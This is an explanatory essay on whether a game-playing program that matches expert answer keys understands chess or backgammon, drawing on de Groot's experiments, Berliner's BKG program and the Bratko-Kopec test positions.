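# Does agreement with expert human answers show that a game-playing program understands?

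## How is a program tested against expert answers, and what could "understand" mean?

Researchers have written programs that play games such as chess, checkers and backgammon since the middle of the twentieth century. They can test a program by having it play a long series of games against opponents of known strength, which takes time and money. A quicker test, which chess teachers also use with pupils, is to set up a position from a book or a master game, let the program choose a move, and check whether an expert would have chosen the same one. This test also seems to provide evidence of understanding that a win or a loss doesn't. A teacher whose pupil finds the right move tends to conclude that the pupil understood the position, and people have drawn the same conclusion about programs. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the program chose the move.

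A test position is a game position in which a player or program is asked to choose a move. The answer key lists the moves that count as correct. A human expert usually chooses these moves, but sometimes an engine (a program built to play the game as strongly as possible) does. The agreement rate is the share of test positions in which the program chooses a move in the answer key, so a program that matches the key in 18 of 24 positions has an agreement rate of 75 percent.

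Kopec and Terrie (2013), in *Test, Evaluate, and Improve Your Chess*, give the reader two minutes per position and ask for a single move, though they accept more than one answer in some positions. They treat moves as "symbols for concepts", so a player who finds the move has shown some sign of having the concept. An answer key is a matter of judgement and can be wrong. When they ran all their positions through a computer for the third edition, they had to replace some positions and change the solutions to others.

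The Dutch psychologist and tournament player Adriaan de Groot (1978) already recognized this in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, which draws on experiments from 1938 to 1943. He defined a good move as one that careful analysis cannot improve on. No machine could carry out that analysis at the time, so he used agreement among experts instead.

### How a program picks a move

A chess player has about 32 legal moves in an average position, by de Groot's count from published master games. A program needs a way to rank them, and the classic design has two parts.

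An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan describes the usual scale, which is in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500, and a queen 850 to 1,000. The function then adds or subtracts points for features such as a far-advanced pawn, pieces with many squares to move to, or an exposed king. Hsu (2025) explains in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that a program needs such a function because it can rarely search to the end of the game and must evaluate the position where it stops.

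The other part is search, in which the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and compares the positions it reaches. Search depth is measured in plies, and a ply is one move by one side. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed combining an evaluation function with minimax, a rule that scores each move by the opponent's best reply.

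In a small example of the rule, White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function has scored the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive scores favoring White.

| White's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Value under minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Black wants the lowest possible score, so Black will answer A with the reply that leads to −2 and B with the reply that leads to 0. White therefore plays B. Move A has the best single outcome in the table and the better average, but White gets neither against an opponent who replies well. With more plies, the program repeats this process, working back from the last ply and taking the lowest number wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

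The number of positions to examine grows quickly with depth. With 35 moves in each position, there are about 1,200 positions after two plies, 1.5 million after four, and 1.8 billion after six. Programs avoid much of this work by skipping replies that cannot change the result. For instance, once a program finds a reply by Black that makes A worse than B, it doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to A. Regan estimates that in chess this can, at best, reduce the branches per ply from 30–40 to about six.

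How much search can achieve depends on the position, and two examples from Kopec and Terrie's book are close to opposite extremes. In the first, from a game in Zurich in 1934, Alexander Alekhine, then world champion, gave check with a knight and then captured with his queen on a square where a pawn could take it. If the pawn takes the queen, it leaves the file in front of its own king, and a white rook gives check down that file and forces mate. A program that counts only pieces and stops searching right after the loss of the queen gives this line a terrible score. If it searches a few plies deeper, the same program finds the mate without needing any ideas about kings or open files.

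In a game between Fuderer and Tartakower, played at Bled in 1950, White pushes a pawn to d6. The move is a lever, which challenges the opponent's pawn structure and whose benefit often appears only many moves later. (Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Levers (Bitboards)* defines a lever more strictly as a pair of opposing pawns that can capture each other, and also uses the word for the push that attacks an enemy pawn.) The published solution gives no sequence of moves, only the reason that the pawn cuts Black's position in two and hinders the development of a bishop and a rook. A strong player who knows the principle can see this at once. A program that counts only pieces cannot detect the advantage until Black's difficulties lead to a loss of material, which may lie well beyond the depth it can search.

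Dice make backgammon hard to search throughout the game. Two dice can show 21 different results (six doubles and fifteen mixed pairs). Hans Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, estimated that a player can play each result in about 20 ways in an average position, which gives some 400 branches per ply. At that rate, three plies lead to 64 million positions, compared with about 43,000 in chess at 35 moves per position. Minimax must also be changed to average over the rolls, because they are random rather than chosen by an opponent. In that average, a mixed pair such as three and one has twice the weight of a double.

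Berliner concluded that a backgammon program would have to depend far more on evaluation than on search, as human players do. His earlier paper *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG* (1977) starts from the same point. Later backgammon programs do look a few plies ahead, but in the 1970s search was so difficult that a program's good move could hardly have come from deep search.

### Why a good move counts as evidence in people

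De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and told them to choose a move as if it were their own tournament game. They had to think aloud while he or an assistant wrote down what they said. His subjects ranged from ordinary club players to two world champions, Alekhine and Max Euwe.

The position de Groot used most, with 19 players, came from one of his own games. White can win by giving up an attacking bishop for a knight. The full proof is long, but the grandmasters didn't need it. They saw in a few short lines that one way for Black to recapture loses a piece, another loses a rook for a bishop or knight, and the third leaves Black tied up. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the exchange. De Groot wrote that for most of them the hard part was thinking of it at all, since it gives away a bishop that looks strong.

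He then compared five grandmasters with five players of the class below master that chess federations call "expert". The grandmasters chose much better moves without calculating much more. Their longest lines averaged 6.8 plies, against 6.6 for the experts, and they considered an average of 4.2 different first moves, against 3.4. On a scale where 10 means a won position, 7 a favourable one and 5 an even one, the grandmasters' moves scored 8.2 and the experts' 5.2, with all five experts missing the win.

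De Groot argued that grandmasters recognise what kind of position they are facing, and so begin their analysis with an advantage. A second experiment supports this explanation. He showed four players a series of positions for a few seconds each, usually ten at most, and had them reconstruct each one from memory. Euwe earned 93 percent of the possible points, as did de Groot, who stood in for the masters. An expert earned 68 percent and a weaker club player 51 percent.

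The samples are small. A comparison of five players with five others on one position could easily miss a modest difference in depth, and the memory experiment had only one player per class. But only an enormous difference in depth could explain the gap in the moves, and de Groot's records rule that out for this position.

So the everyday inference from a good move to understanding assumes that people can examine only a limited number of positions before moving, which is a fact about human limits rather than about chess itself. Kopec and Terrie put that number somewhere between fifty and two hundred. Nobody can find a move like the pawn push to d6 by brute enumeration of so few positions. If a person regularly finds such moves in positions that are new to them, about the only explanation left is that they recognize some relevant feature.

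Kopec and Terrie mention programs that examine many billions of positions. A move that would be good evidence of recognition in a person may, in such a program, come from counting pieces at the end of a very large number of lines of play. The program may still understand, but the right move has lost most of its value as evidence, so someone who wants to credit the program with understanding needs other grounds.

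De Groot saw part of this in an epilogue written in 1963, when chess programs still played poorly. He noted that the standard scheme for a program has a fixed way of generating moves, a fixed rule for stopping, one evaluation function and a final choice by minimax. That resembles the analysis a player might publish after the game, but not what his subjects did at the board, where the goal, the moves under consideration and the standard for judging them kept changing as they thought.

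Even people can choose the right move without understanding why it is right. In another of de Groot's positions, the best first move was a pawn advance whose correct follow-up is very hard to find. None of the five players who tried the position found the follow-up, though some considered the advance and even played it, "for the wrong reasons" as de Groot put it. Those who played it would have matched an answer key. De Groot could tell that their reasons were wrong only because he had them think aloud.

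### Two things the word can mean

Some disagreements about whether a program understands chess are about what "understand" means. Functional understanding means choosing a move because of the features that make it right, and doing so in other positions that share them. This is close to De Groot's account of mastery, in which understanding means knowing the whole field well enough to recognise a case as one of a type and know the treatment that type calls for. Conscious understanding involves awareness or meaning for the one who understands, beyond any pattern of behaviour.

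A person can feel strongly that they understand a position and be wrong, as when a beginner confidently walks into checkmate. It is less clear how much functional understanding is possible without awareness, but strong players rely on much that they cannot put into words. The grandmaster Paul Keres gave a very short report on the position with the bishop exchange, ending with the unqualified judgement that White would win. De Groot thought this judgement must rest on intuition.

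Functional understanding can be tested with ordinary evidence. An experimenter can alter a position so that the reason for the move disappears, then see whether the program still plays it. The experimenter can also build new positions that look different but where the same reason applies. Examining how the program works internally helps too. Anyone can read a hand-written evaluation function and see whether it has a term for shut-in bishops. A neural network learns its own numerical settings from examples, so researchers have to search for whatever serves the same purpose and then test whether disturbing it changes the move. The rate of agreement with expert answers is also evidence, but it is weak.

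None of this shows whether a program consciously understands. *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of how far a program that follows human-written rules can be said to "think". More right answers will not settle that question, because each is equally compatible with awareness and its absence. The spoken reasons of de Groot's subjects carry some weight because the listener is also human and has a fair idea of what experience goes with such words. When a program prints "the bishop is shut in", the sentence is just more output, and the programmer may have typed it. A theory of which physical or computational arrangements give rise to consciousness could help, together with an inspection of whether the program has them, but no such theory is generally accepted. Tests with answer keys can therefore provide evidence only about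 understanding in the functional sense, and even that is difficult because several quite different processes can produce the same move.

### Four ways to arrive at the expert's move

Go back to the game at Bled, and suppose that a program pushes the pawn to d6, as the answer key requires.

The program may have chosen the pawn move because something in it responds to the feature that makes the move good, which is that the pawn shuts in a bishop and a rook. Functional understanding means grasping the reason for a move in this way. If this explanation is right, the program should make similar pawn moves in positions that look different but share the feature. It should also not push the pawn when Black's bishop is already out and the push achieves nothing.

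Search could yield the same move with no such response. The program could look far enough ahead to reach positions in which Black, with two pieces out of play, has lost a pawn, and choose the move because the piece count favors it. If so, it should play a different move when its search is cut by some number of plies. But search is a clear alternative to understanding only in positions of this kind. In Alekhine's game, the move is right because it forces mate, so a search that has found the mate has in some sense found the reason.

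A program can also match expert answers because it has learned from thousands of expert games to give the move an expert would give, or because its programmer has adjusted it until it does well on one particular test. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*, Marsland considered the objection to such adjustment serious in principle, but he thought that in practice working on the lever positions had taught programmers something real about pawns. A program that imitates experts should copy their mistakes along with their good moves, and it should do worse in positions unlike any that experts have played. But imitation and understanding are not sharply distinct, because the most efficient way to predict experts' moves over a wide enough range of positions may be to learn the features that experts themselves respond to.

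The remaining possibility is that the program matched the expert answer by luck, which is more likely than it seems. If a position has 32 legal moves and one correct answer, a random choice is right about 3 percent of the time. But de Groot estimated that at least nine legal moves in ten don't deserve serious thought, which leaves three or four. A program that avoids obvious blunders and then picks at random among four candidates will, on average, match the expert answer in a quarter of the positions, or six out of 24. Luck is an implausible explanation for a high score over a whole test, but it could explain a correct answer in a single hard position, especially when many programs take the test. In Marsland's comparison of 21 chess programs, three found the pawn sacrifice in one of the hardest positions, and he allowed that such successes might have been luck.

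One choice can also have several of these causes at once. A programmer may fit the weights of an evaluation function to master games, add a term for shut-in bishops because a book recommends it, and then have the program search eight plies using that function. If the program then pushes the pawn to d6, imitation, a built-in principle and search have all contributed to the move, but it counts as a single correct answer in the agreement rate.

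## What did Berliner infer when his backgammon program matched book answers?

Hans Berliner won the world correspondence chess championship in 1968 and then, as he recalls in *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980), spent six years on a chess program that he hoped would approach the game as a master does. He gave it up because he wanted to learn how to build a good evaluation function, and in chess he couldn't separate the effect of the evaluation from the effect of the search, which sometimes finds a gain by accident. Berliner called search a "contaminant". In 1974 he started on BKG, a backgammon program that used almost no search, so its correct plays would have to come from its evaluation function.

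In backgammon, each player has 15 pieces, called men, on a track of 24 points. The players roll two dice to move their men, and they move in opposite directions. Once all of a player's men have reached the last six points (the home board), the player can start taking them off the board, or bearing off. The first player to bear off all 15 wins. A player can't land on a point where the opponent has two or more men. A man alone on a point is a blot, and it goes back to the start if an enemy man lands on it. A player who loses before bearing off any men loses a gammon and pays twice the stake. Either player may offer to double the stake during the game, and an opponent who declines loses at the old stake.

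For each roll, BKG listed the legal plays, scored the position each would produce, and made the play with the highest score. It ignored the opponent's replies except when judging the danger to a blot, when it counted the opponent's possible rolls that would hit. It also had precomputed tables for the last stage of bearing off. Berliner therefore knew exactly which parts of the program still relied on looking ahead.

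### Seventy-four problems from a book

BKG gave the right answer more than 70 percent of the time on problems from typical beginners' books. For a harder test, Berliner (1977, *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG*) used Tim Holland's *Better Backgammon*, an intermediate text with 74 problems that BKG could attempt. He sorted these problems into seven categories by the main knowledge each required, and admitted that the sorting was rather arbitrary.

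| Category | Problems | Points earned | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General positional play | 28 | 18.75 | 67 |
| Bearing off in a pure race | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Bearing off while enemy men can still hit | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Back game | 8 | 3.25 | 41 |
| Timing | 13 | 4 | 31 |
| Advanced defense | 6 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Defense | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 74 | 34.5 | 47 |

Berliner printed 22 percent for the 2 points out of 11 and 6 percent for the half point out of 6, but his own counts give 18 and 8 percent. A back game is a defensive formation in which the side that is behind holds two points in the opponent's home board and waits to hit a man late in the game. Timing is how long a side can keep a good formation before its rolls force the side to break it up.

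The problems usually had about three plausible answers, and BKG could nearly always tell which plays those were, so Berliner treated a score of 33 percent or less as more or less the result of chance. BKG's 47 percent is a fifth of the way from that guessing rate to a perfect score: (0.466 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.20. A guesser would average 24.7 points on 74 such problems, with a standard error of √(74 × ⅓ × ⅔), or about 4.1 points. BKG's 34.5 points are about 2.4 standard errors above that average, and guessing would do that well roughly once in a hundred attempts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the total, but the margin is small. Berliner wrote in his abstract that BKG solves a high percentage of intermediate problems in books, which overstates the result if he meant Holland's book.

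BKG's entire margin over guessing comes from two categories, positional play and pure races, where it earned 23.75 points out of 33 and guessing would give 11. On the other 41 problems it earned 10.75 points, less than the 13.7 that guessing would give.

Berliner drew much the same conclusion. He credited BKG with a good understanding of positional advantages, called most of the rest mediocre at best, and listed what was missing. For instance, BKG did not account for control of the points where an enemy blot might land in the next roll or two. He used the test to find out what to add to the program, so a low score in a category was more useful to him than a high one.

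Berliner said that he had written no specific back-game knowledge into BKG, yet the program earned 41 percent on the back-game problems, more than on timing or defense. With only eight problems, its 3.25 points could easily be luck. But a reader who had only the table would have concluded that BKG understood the back game better than any other contested part of the game except positional play.

The perfect score in pure races raises a different difficulty, because near the end of a race BKG looked up the average number of rolls it would need after each play and chose the play with the lowest average. In one of Berliner's examples, almost every human player would move a man from the 21 point to the 23 point. Moving from 22 to 24 is slightly better, with an average of 2.739 rolls instead of 2.748, and the whole difference comes from the chance of rolling double ones. Berliner then worked out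 a rule that people could use: with a small odd number of men left, play to get the most out of doubles. BKG did not have this rule and compared only the averages in its tables.

In a race, a play is right because it leaves fewer rolls to finish, so in a sense the tables' answers depended on what made the move right, as a chess search's do when it finds checkmate. But nothing in the tables applied to positions outside them. BKG relied on a rougher formula until a race came within range of the tables. Berliner's technical report *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (1977) describes how it would often suddenly double at that point in a close race, although little had changed on the board since the previous roll. A player who understood races would not have changed its assessment then.

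### Credit for the main point

The fractions in the table come from an unusual scoring rule. Berliner gave BKG part credit for an answer that was not quite right but showed that it "understood the main point of the problem". He also deducted part of the credit when BKG found the correct answer without understanding the problem. He was trying to measure something closer to functional understanding than to plain agreement, and he saw that counting matching moves could overstate or understate BKG's understanding.

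A scorer would have difficulty knowing which had happened. In a sample game in the technical report, between Berliner and BKG, the program hits a blot. Berliner comments that it does so because it knows nothing of back games and will hit whatever it safely can. Hitting too many men can help an opponent build a back game, but he adds that the back game here was unsound anyway. BKG's move was therefore acceptable, even though the program did not take the danger into account. Berliner could see this because he knew which considerations the program contained.

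Berliner (1980), in *Making Judgments*, shows what a more careful check would look like. In the last game of a later match, which BKG played against the world champion, it had a back game and was also trying to trap an enemy man. It rolled a five and a one. The watching experts mostly suggested plays that kept its blockade intact. BKG moved one man from the 13 point to the 8 point and another from 3 to 2, which broke up part of the blockade but gave it a stronger attack. Its evaluation gave this play 687 points and its third choice, one of the experts' favorites, 672. The two plays differed on six terms:

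| Term in the evaluation | Play BKG made | Third choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the enemy man | 177 | 131 | +46 |
| Condition of own home board | 96 | 110 | −14 |
| Attack | 37 | 21 | +16 |
| Defensive situation | 246 | 260 | −14 |
| Long-term position | −2 | 11 | −13 |
| Safety of own men | −12 | −4 | −8 |

(The differences add up to 13, two less than the gap between the totals.) Containment and attack determined the choice of move. Berliner adds that without the back game, the safety term would have outweighed the attack term, and BKG would not have left two blots in its home board. Anyone with the program could test this claim by removing the back game from the position and running the program again.

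A printout like this gives a scorer a basis for saying whether BKG found a move for the right reason. Berliner and Ackley (1982), in *The QBKG System*, later turned the idea into a program that produces critical analyses of possible backgammon moves. But a term named "attack" measures attack only as well as its formula does. Someone must also decide what the main idea of each problem is, and whether a partial grasp of it earns a quarter of a point or half a point. In 1977 Berliner did not say how he had made these decisions, or whether he had looked at the terms at all.

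The 34.5 points therefore depend partly on Berliner's opinion. He must have given part credit on at least three problems, since three of the category totals are fractions, and he may have done so on many more. Removing less than two points would bring the total within two standard errors of guessing. The rule also makes the guessing baseline uncertain, because a strict scorer would take points off for every lucky match, lowering a guesser's score below 33 percent, while part credit for near misses would raise it. Berliner would have done better to report the number of matching moves next to his own score, so that readers could see how much his judgments about understanding had added or removed.

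Berliner was less careful about agreement on opening plays. In the technical report he observed that BKG's evaluation produced almost all the recommended ones, and took this as "confirming the validity of the evaluation process." It is some confirmation, because BKG had no stored list of openings. But openings come up in every game, and a programmer who sees a strange one will naturally adjust the weights until the program stops playing it. Agreement produced this way is weak evidence of how well the program evaluates positions nobody has checked.

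### Tuned and untuned scores

Two years later, the score on Holland's book was much higher. In *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, Berliner (1979) reported 45 percent for an older version, BKG 8.0, on the 74 problems, and 66 percent for BKG 9.7 on the full set of 77. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from about 0.18 to 0.49, and the later score is about six standard errors above chance. The three extra problems make little difference, because even if BKG 9.7 solved all three, it still solved about 65 percent of the rest.

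The comparison favors the older program, BKG 8.0, because Berliner had used the book's problems to set some of its parameters. He thought 45 percent was about the best it could do. BKG 9.7 had not been tested on the book beforehand.

Berliner attributed most of the gain to a change in how the evaluation function combined its terms. Earlier versions had sorted positions into classes, each with its own weights. Where two classes met, a tiny change on the board could cause a jump in the score, and the program would make bad moves to stay on the favorable side of the boundary. Berliner called this the blemish effect. The new method let the weights shift smoothly with the position, so that the safety of a blot, for example, could gradually count for less as the defense behind it grew stronger. He called the method SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients, which are the slowly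 changing quantities that set the weights. The newer versions had only about 15 to 20 percent more backgammon knowledge, which he thought could not account for the improvement. Many book problems come in pairs of similar positions with different answers, and a program has to take some account of context to get both right.

If Berliner is right about the cause, the second score is much better evidence of functional understanding than the first, because BKG had mostly the same facts about backgammon as before but had become better at applying them where they were relevant.

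Still, 66 percent is not quite a score on fresh material, because the failures of 1977 had shown Berliner which kinds of knowledge BKG lacked, and he had announced plans to supply some of them. A program can benefit from a test in this way even if nobody tunes its weights on it. It is also unclear whether he scored the later versions by the same rule. In 1977 he wrote that BKG had just begun to solve nine of the problems it used to miss. Nine more points would have brought it to 59 percent, yet his later figure for the best version before SNAC is 45 percent. Perhaps BKG had also begun to miss problems it used to solve, or perhaps Berliner had become a stricter judge.

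By 1980 Berliner had stopped tuning on book problems, for two reasons. Many of the problems were too contrived and came up very rarely in play, so a program could get better at them without getting better at backgammon. The book's answers were also "quite often wrong". Stronger programs later confirmed the same of another standard text, by Paul Magriel. Tuning a program to match wrong answers raises its agreement rate but makes it play worse. Wrong answers also make the 66 percent figure harder to interpret, since some of the moves counted as BKG's misses may have been better than the book's.

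### The champion's moves as an answer key

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8 played an exhibition match to seven points against Luigi Villa of Italy, who had won the world championship the day before. BKG won 7–1, becoming the first program to beat a world champion at a board or card game.

Berliner later went through the games and gave BKG the 80 positions in which Villa had had a real choice. BKG chose Villa's play in 51 of them (64 percent). In the other 29, Berliner judged BKG's play clearly better once and clearly worse seven times. He said it would take a group of better players than himself to decide the remaining 21.

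If every undecided play was as good as Villa's, BKG did at least as well as the champion in 73 of the 80 positions, or 91 percent. If every undecided play was worse, it did so in 52, or 65 percent. The agreement rate of 64 percent is just below that range because every departure from Villa's play counts as a mistake, including the one that improved on it. This rate is not comparable with the 66 percent on Holland's book, because Holland chose hard problems, while a match includes many plays that any competent player would make.

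Berliner also reviewed BKG's own side of the match. He concluded that it had failed to make the best play in eight of 73 unforced situations, that only one of those errors caused it any trouble, and that Villa had played better. These judgments are less reliable than they look, because Berliner was an intermediate player who thought himself only slightly better than his program, and he admitted that he was not fully qualified to assess its moves. A judge at about the same level as the program will miss some of its errors, perhaps especially those that come from ideas he put into it.

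### Plays that experts disputed

Kit Woolsey and Kent Goulding criticized two of BKG's plays in the match in their backgammon magazine article *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon* (1982). In one, BKG rolled a four and a two and kept its home board tidy, though many fives and sixes on the next roll would then force it to give up an important point. A good human player would have accepted a shattered home board for one turn to avoid this. In the other, BKG left a blot exposed to get a stronger formation, although it would have to spend its next roll rescuing the blot even if Villa didn't hit it. Woolsey and Goulding blamed both plays on the program's inability to look ahead.

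Woolsey and Goulding were right that BKG did not look ahead in these positions, but an evaluation function can contain some knowledge of the future. In the first game, BKG had to leave a blot in one of two places. It chose the second, where 13 of the 36 possible rolls would hit the blot, over the first, where 11 would. The safer-looking play would have left two other men on the 9 point, far from the next point BKG held. Those men would soon have had to move, and BKG would probably have had to expose one of them. BKG's evaluation function had a term for that kind of later danger, and the term outweighed the two extra rolls. Berliner remarked that any expert would make this play without thinking. BKG could take account of the future where Berliner had given it a suitable term, but Woolsey and Goulding had found two positions where the terms were not good enough.

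Berliner offered a play from late in the last game as proof of strategic understanding. BKG had a back game and rolled double two. It could have kept its two points in Villa's home board, but only by breaking up its own. Instead it brought three men from the 22 point to the 20 point, moved another from 3 to 1, and started to run for home. Berliner explained that a back game is useless without a good home board, since a player who finally hits a man must be able to contain it. Holding on, he said, would only have risked a gammon. He wrote that the professionals present widely approved of BKG's understanding here.

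At least one expert, Barclay Cooke, objected to BKG's play, calling it cowardly in *The Computers* (1980), a column in a Las Vegas backgammon magazine. The play left BKG 35 pips behind (a pip is one point of movement for one man), with Villa to roll and five of BKG's men stuck on a single point. Cooke wanted to hold both defensive points and accept a damaged home board, which BKG might later rebuild. He thought the danger of a gammon was largely an illusion. BKG went on to win the game and the match by outrunning Villa without hitting him. Cooke replied, correctly, that a lucky result does not justify a play, but he offered to yield if the analyst Danny Kleinman sided with the computer.

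Even if Berliner was right about the move, he published no list of terms for it, though he did for the five and one. The principle about home boards is his account of why a professional would make the play. BKG may have made it for that reason, or because its evaluation generally favored running home once it was in trouble. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Earlier in the same game, when its back game still had prospects, BKG chose moves that left blots for Villa to hit, since being hit would slow its men down and keep its defense intact for longer. It treated the back game differently as the position changed, but the positions differed in many ways besides the home board. A better test would be to restore the home board, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether BKG still ran.

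### Competition against testimony

Berliner ended his account of the match by arguing that games have a great advantage for research because organized competition can reliably detect differences in skill. Where such contests are impossible, people must rely on expert testimony to evaluate AI systems, which he considered "clearly less desirable". An answer key is written expert testimony, and his own experience with Holland's book and the double two supports this view.

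Berliner had better evidence of this kind than the Villa match. He estimated that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class opponent about a third of the time. A player as strong as Villa would win half the time. BKG's win was therefore only one and a half times as likely if it was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player, so one match does little to decide between the two. BKG was also lucky with the dice. In the final race it outrolled Villa by 31 pips over 12 turns each, about one and a half standard deviations by Berliner's figure for a single roll. That brought its chance of winning only to about 20 percent, and then it threw a double six. Berliner told Villa afterwards that they both knew Villa was the better player.

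Longer series of games give better evidence. BKG 8.0 won 56 percent of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine, and BKG 9.5 won 78 percent in a set of 100 games. Berliner's new versions won about 62 percent of the points against BKG 8.0. These results agree with the program's higher score on Holland's problems, and they don't depend on Holland's answers or on anyone's opinion of what BKG had understood.

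A program's share of points won measures its strength, but not whether it knows what a back game needs, which Berliner had tried to capture with his scoring rule. To judge that, he still had to look at particular positions and the evaluation terms behind each move. He next planned to generate many similar positions that call for judgment, and to adjust the evaluation until BKG answered every one correctly. This plan required a source of correct answers, and by his account top players disagreed a great deal about the right moves.

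Berliner hoped that simulation would help, because BKG could play a position out against itself many times and count the results. Bishop (1979) reports in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* that Berliner did this for a double Villa had declined in the second game, and told a newspaper reporter that the watching experts had been right to say Villa should have accepted. The method needs no expert answers to check against, but Berliner had already noted in 1977 that its results are reliable only for the kinds of position BKG plays well.

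## Can test positions separate knowledge from search?

Berliner isolated his program's knowledge by building a backgammon player with almost no search. Chess researchers couldn't do the same, because every strong chess program searched. Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist, and Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, tried to separate knowledge from search with test positions instead. In 1982 they published 24 positions, half meant to be solvable by search and half meant to require knowledge. Programmers used the Bratko-Kopec test as a standard measure for more than a decade.

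### Tactics and levers

Kopec and Terrie write that in the twelve tactical positions, a player who lacks chess knowledge can make up for it by calculating, because the right move forces mate, wins material, meets a threat or clearly improves the position. In the other twelve, the right move is a lever, and Bratko and Kopec counted a pawn move as a lever only if it offered to trade that pawn. They thought calculation could not replace knowledge in these positions.

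In one of the tactical positions, Black gives up the queen with check, White's king takes it, a bishop move gives check from two pieces at once, and a rook delivers mate. In one of the lever positions, from a 1932 game between Bogoljubow and Spielmann, White gives up a pawn by pushing it to d5. At the end of the published line, White controls an open file and has a strong knight in the center, and Black's pawns are split into three groups. Both solutions are five plies long, so a five-ply search reaches the end of each. The search finds checkmate in the tactical position, but in the lever position a program that counts only pieces finds that White is a pawn down.

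Bratko and Kopec predicted that strong programs would do better on tactics than people of the same rating. They also predicted that programs would find an important positional move only when it won material within the depth of their search. Some of the twelve lever positions did turn out to be solvable by search alone, as the second prediction allows.

The player has two minutes per position and may list up to four moves in order of preference. Under the rules in Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, the move in the answer key earns 1 point if listed first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 1/4 if fourth. (Marsland recalls that the original paper asked for at most three moves.) This partial credit rewards guessing. Suppose a player can always narrow the choice to four moves that include the right one, but can't tell which it is. Naming one of them at random earns an average of 6 points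 out of 24. Listing all four in random order earns an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52 points per position, for a total of 12.5.

Most programs could not use this option, because the shortcuts in their search left them without a reliable second and third choice.

A table then converts the total into an Elo rating, a number for playing strength worked out from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them. Benn and Kopec, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, used this version:

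| Score | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 | 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1300–1599 | 1600–1799 | 1800–1999 | 2000–2199 | 2200–2399 | 2400+ |

The guesser with 12.5 points would be rated about 2200, where master level begins. Real players often leave the right move off their lists, so nobody reaches that score by guessing alone. But because of the partial credit, a middling total can reflect a good sense of which moves are plausible rather than a grasp of which one is right.

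### Results from 1981 to 1993

Bratko and Kopec tested 35 people and 12 programs. The human scores ran from 2 to 21 and rose with the players' ratings, according to Regan. The best program, Ken Thompson's Belle, scored 18.25 points, 11 from tactical positions and 7.25 from levers. The 12 programs averaged 5.3 points on tactics and 2.8 on levers.

Eight years later, Marsland collected results for 21 programs, mostly from entrants to the world computer championship. The averages had risen to 9.9 on tactics and 5.5 on levers. Eleven programs solved at least 11 of the 12 tactical positions, but only five solved more than half of the levers, and the best, Cray Blitz, solved eight.

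Benn and Kopec tested six commercial programs in the early 1990s and introduced a measure of how far a program leans toward tactics. With T for the tactical score, L for the lever score and S for the total, the bias is

B = 12 × (T − L) / S.

The bias is 0 when the tactics and lever scores are equal, 12 when all the points come from tactics, and −12 when they all come from levers. M.Chess scored 12 on tactics and 3 on levers, so its bias was 12 × (12 − 3) / 15 = 7.2.

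| Program | T | L | S | B | Rating from the test | Rating from games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.Chess | 12 | 3 | 15 | 7.20 | 2300 | 2127 |
| Sargon V | 10 | 4 | 14 | 5.14 | 2250 | none |
| Zarkov 2.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6.46 | 2200 | 2018 |
| CM3000 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 2.77 | 2200 | 1938 |
| Excel 68000 | 8 | 4.25 | 12.25 | 3.67 | 2150 | 1915 |
| Sargon IV | 7 | 4 | 11 | 3.27 | 2100 | none |

The game ratings come from a Swedish list based on hundreds of games per program. Every program did better on tactical positions, and Benn and Kopec took this to confirm the original result.

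The bias measure is hard to compare across programs with different total scores. In 1981 the weakest program, Chess Challenger 10, got the maximum bias of 12 by solving one tactical position and nothing else. Totals above 12 points limit the bias, because neither half of the test is worth more than 12. A program with 15 points can't have a bias above 7.2, and one with full marks must have a bias of 0. M.Chess therefore had the largest bias its total allowed, while Belle had about 2.5 out of a possible 3.8. A fall in bias from one generation of programs to the next could simply mean that the programs had run out of tactical positions to solve.

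People usually have a positive bias too. Kopec and Terrie report that players who score below 15 usually do better on tactics than on levers, and that masters improve mainly on levers. A club player who examines a few dozen positions per move will thus tend to have a positive bias without searching deeply. The bias is evidence about search only if it is larger than that of people with the same rating. Kopec and Terrie say that the programs leaned further toward tactics than such people, which supports the prediction about tactics but doesn't show how the programs found the levers they solved.

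### Levers solved without pawn knowledge

Marsland's results list every program's choice in every position, and the lever positions varied widely in difficulty. Of the 21 programs, 20 solved one lever position, 18 solved another and 17 solved a third. These three positions account for 55 of the 116 lever solutions in his data. No program found the pawn push to d5 in the position from the game between Bogoljubow and Spielmann.

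The lever that 20 programs solved is a pawn sacrifice on e6 from a 1928 game that White won by mate on move 20. Kopec and Terrie concede that the sacrifice is arguably "a very tactical move". Another easy lever is a temporary pawn sacrifice in a rook ending, after which White's king advances and wins. In both cases a program may well find the benefit by searching. The d5 push, by contrast, brings advantages that a program must be able to value when its search stops. The results fit Bratko and Kopec's prediction, but they also mean that a lever score of three or four shows very little knowledge of pawns.

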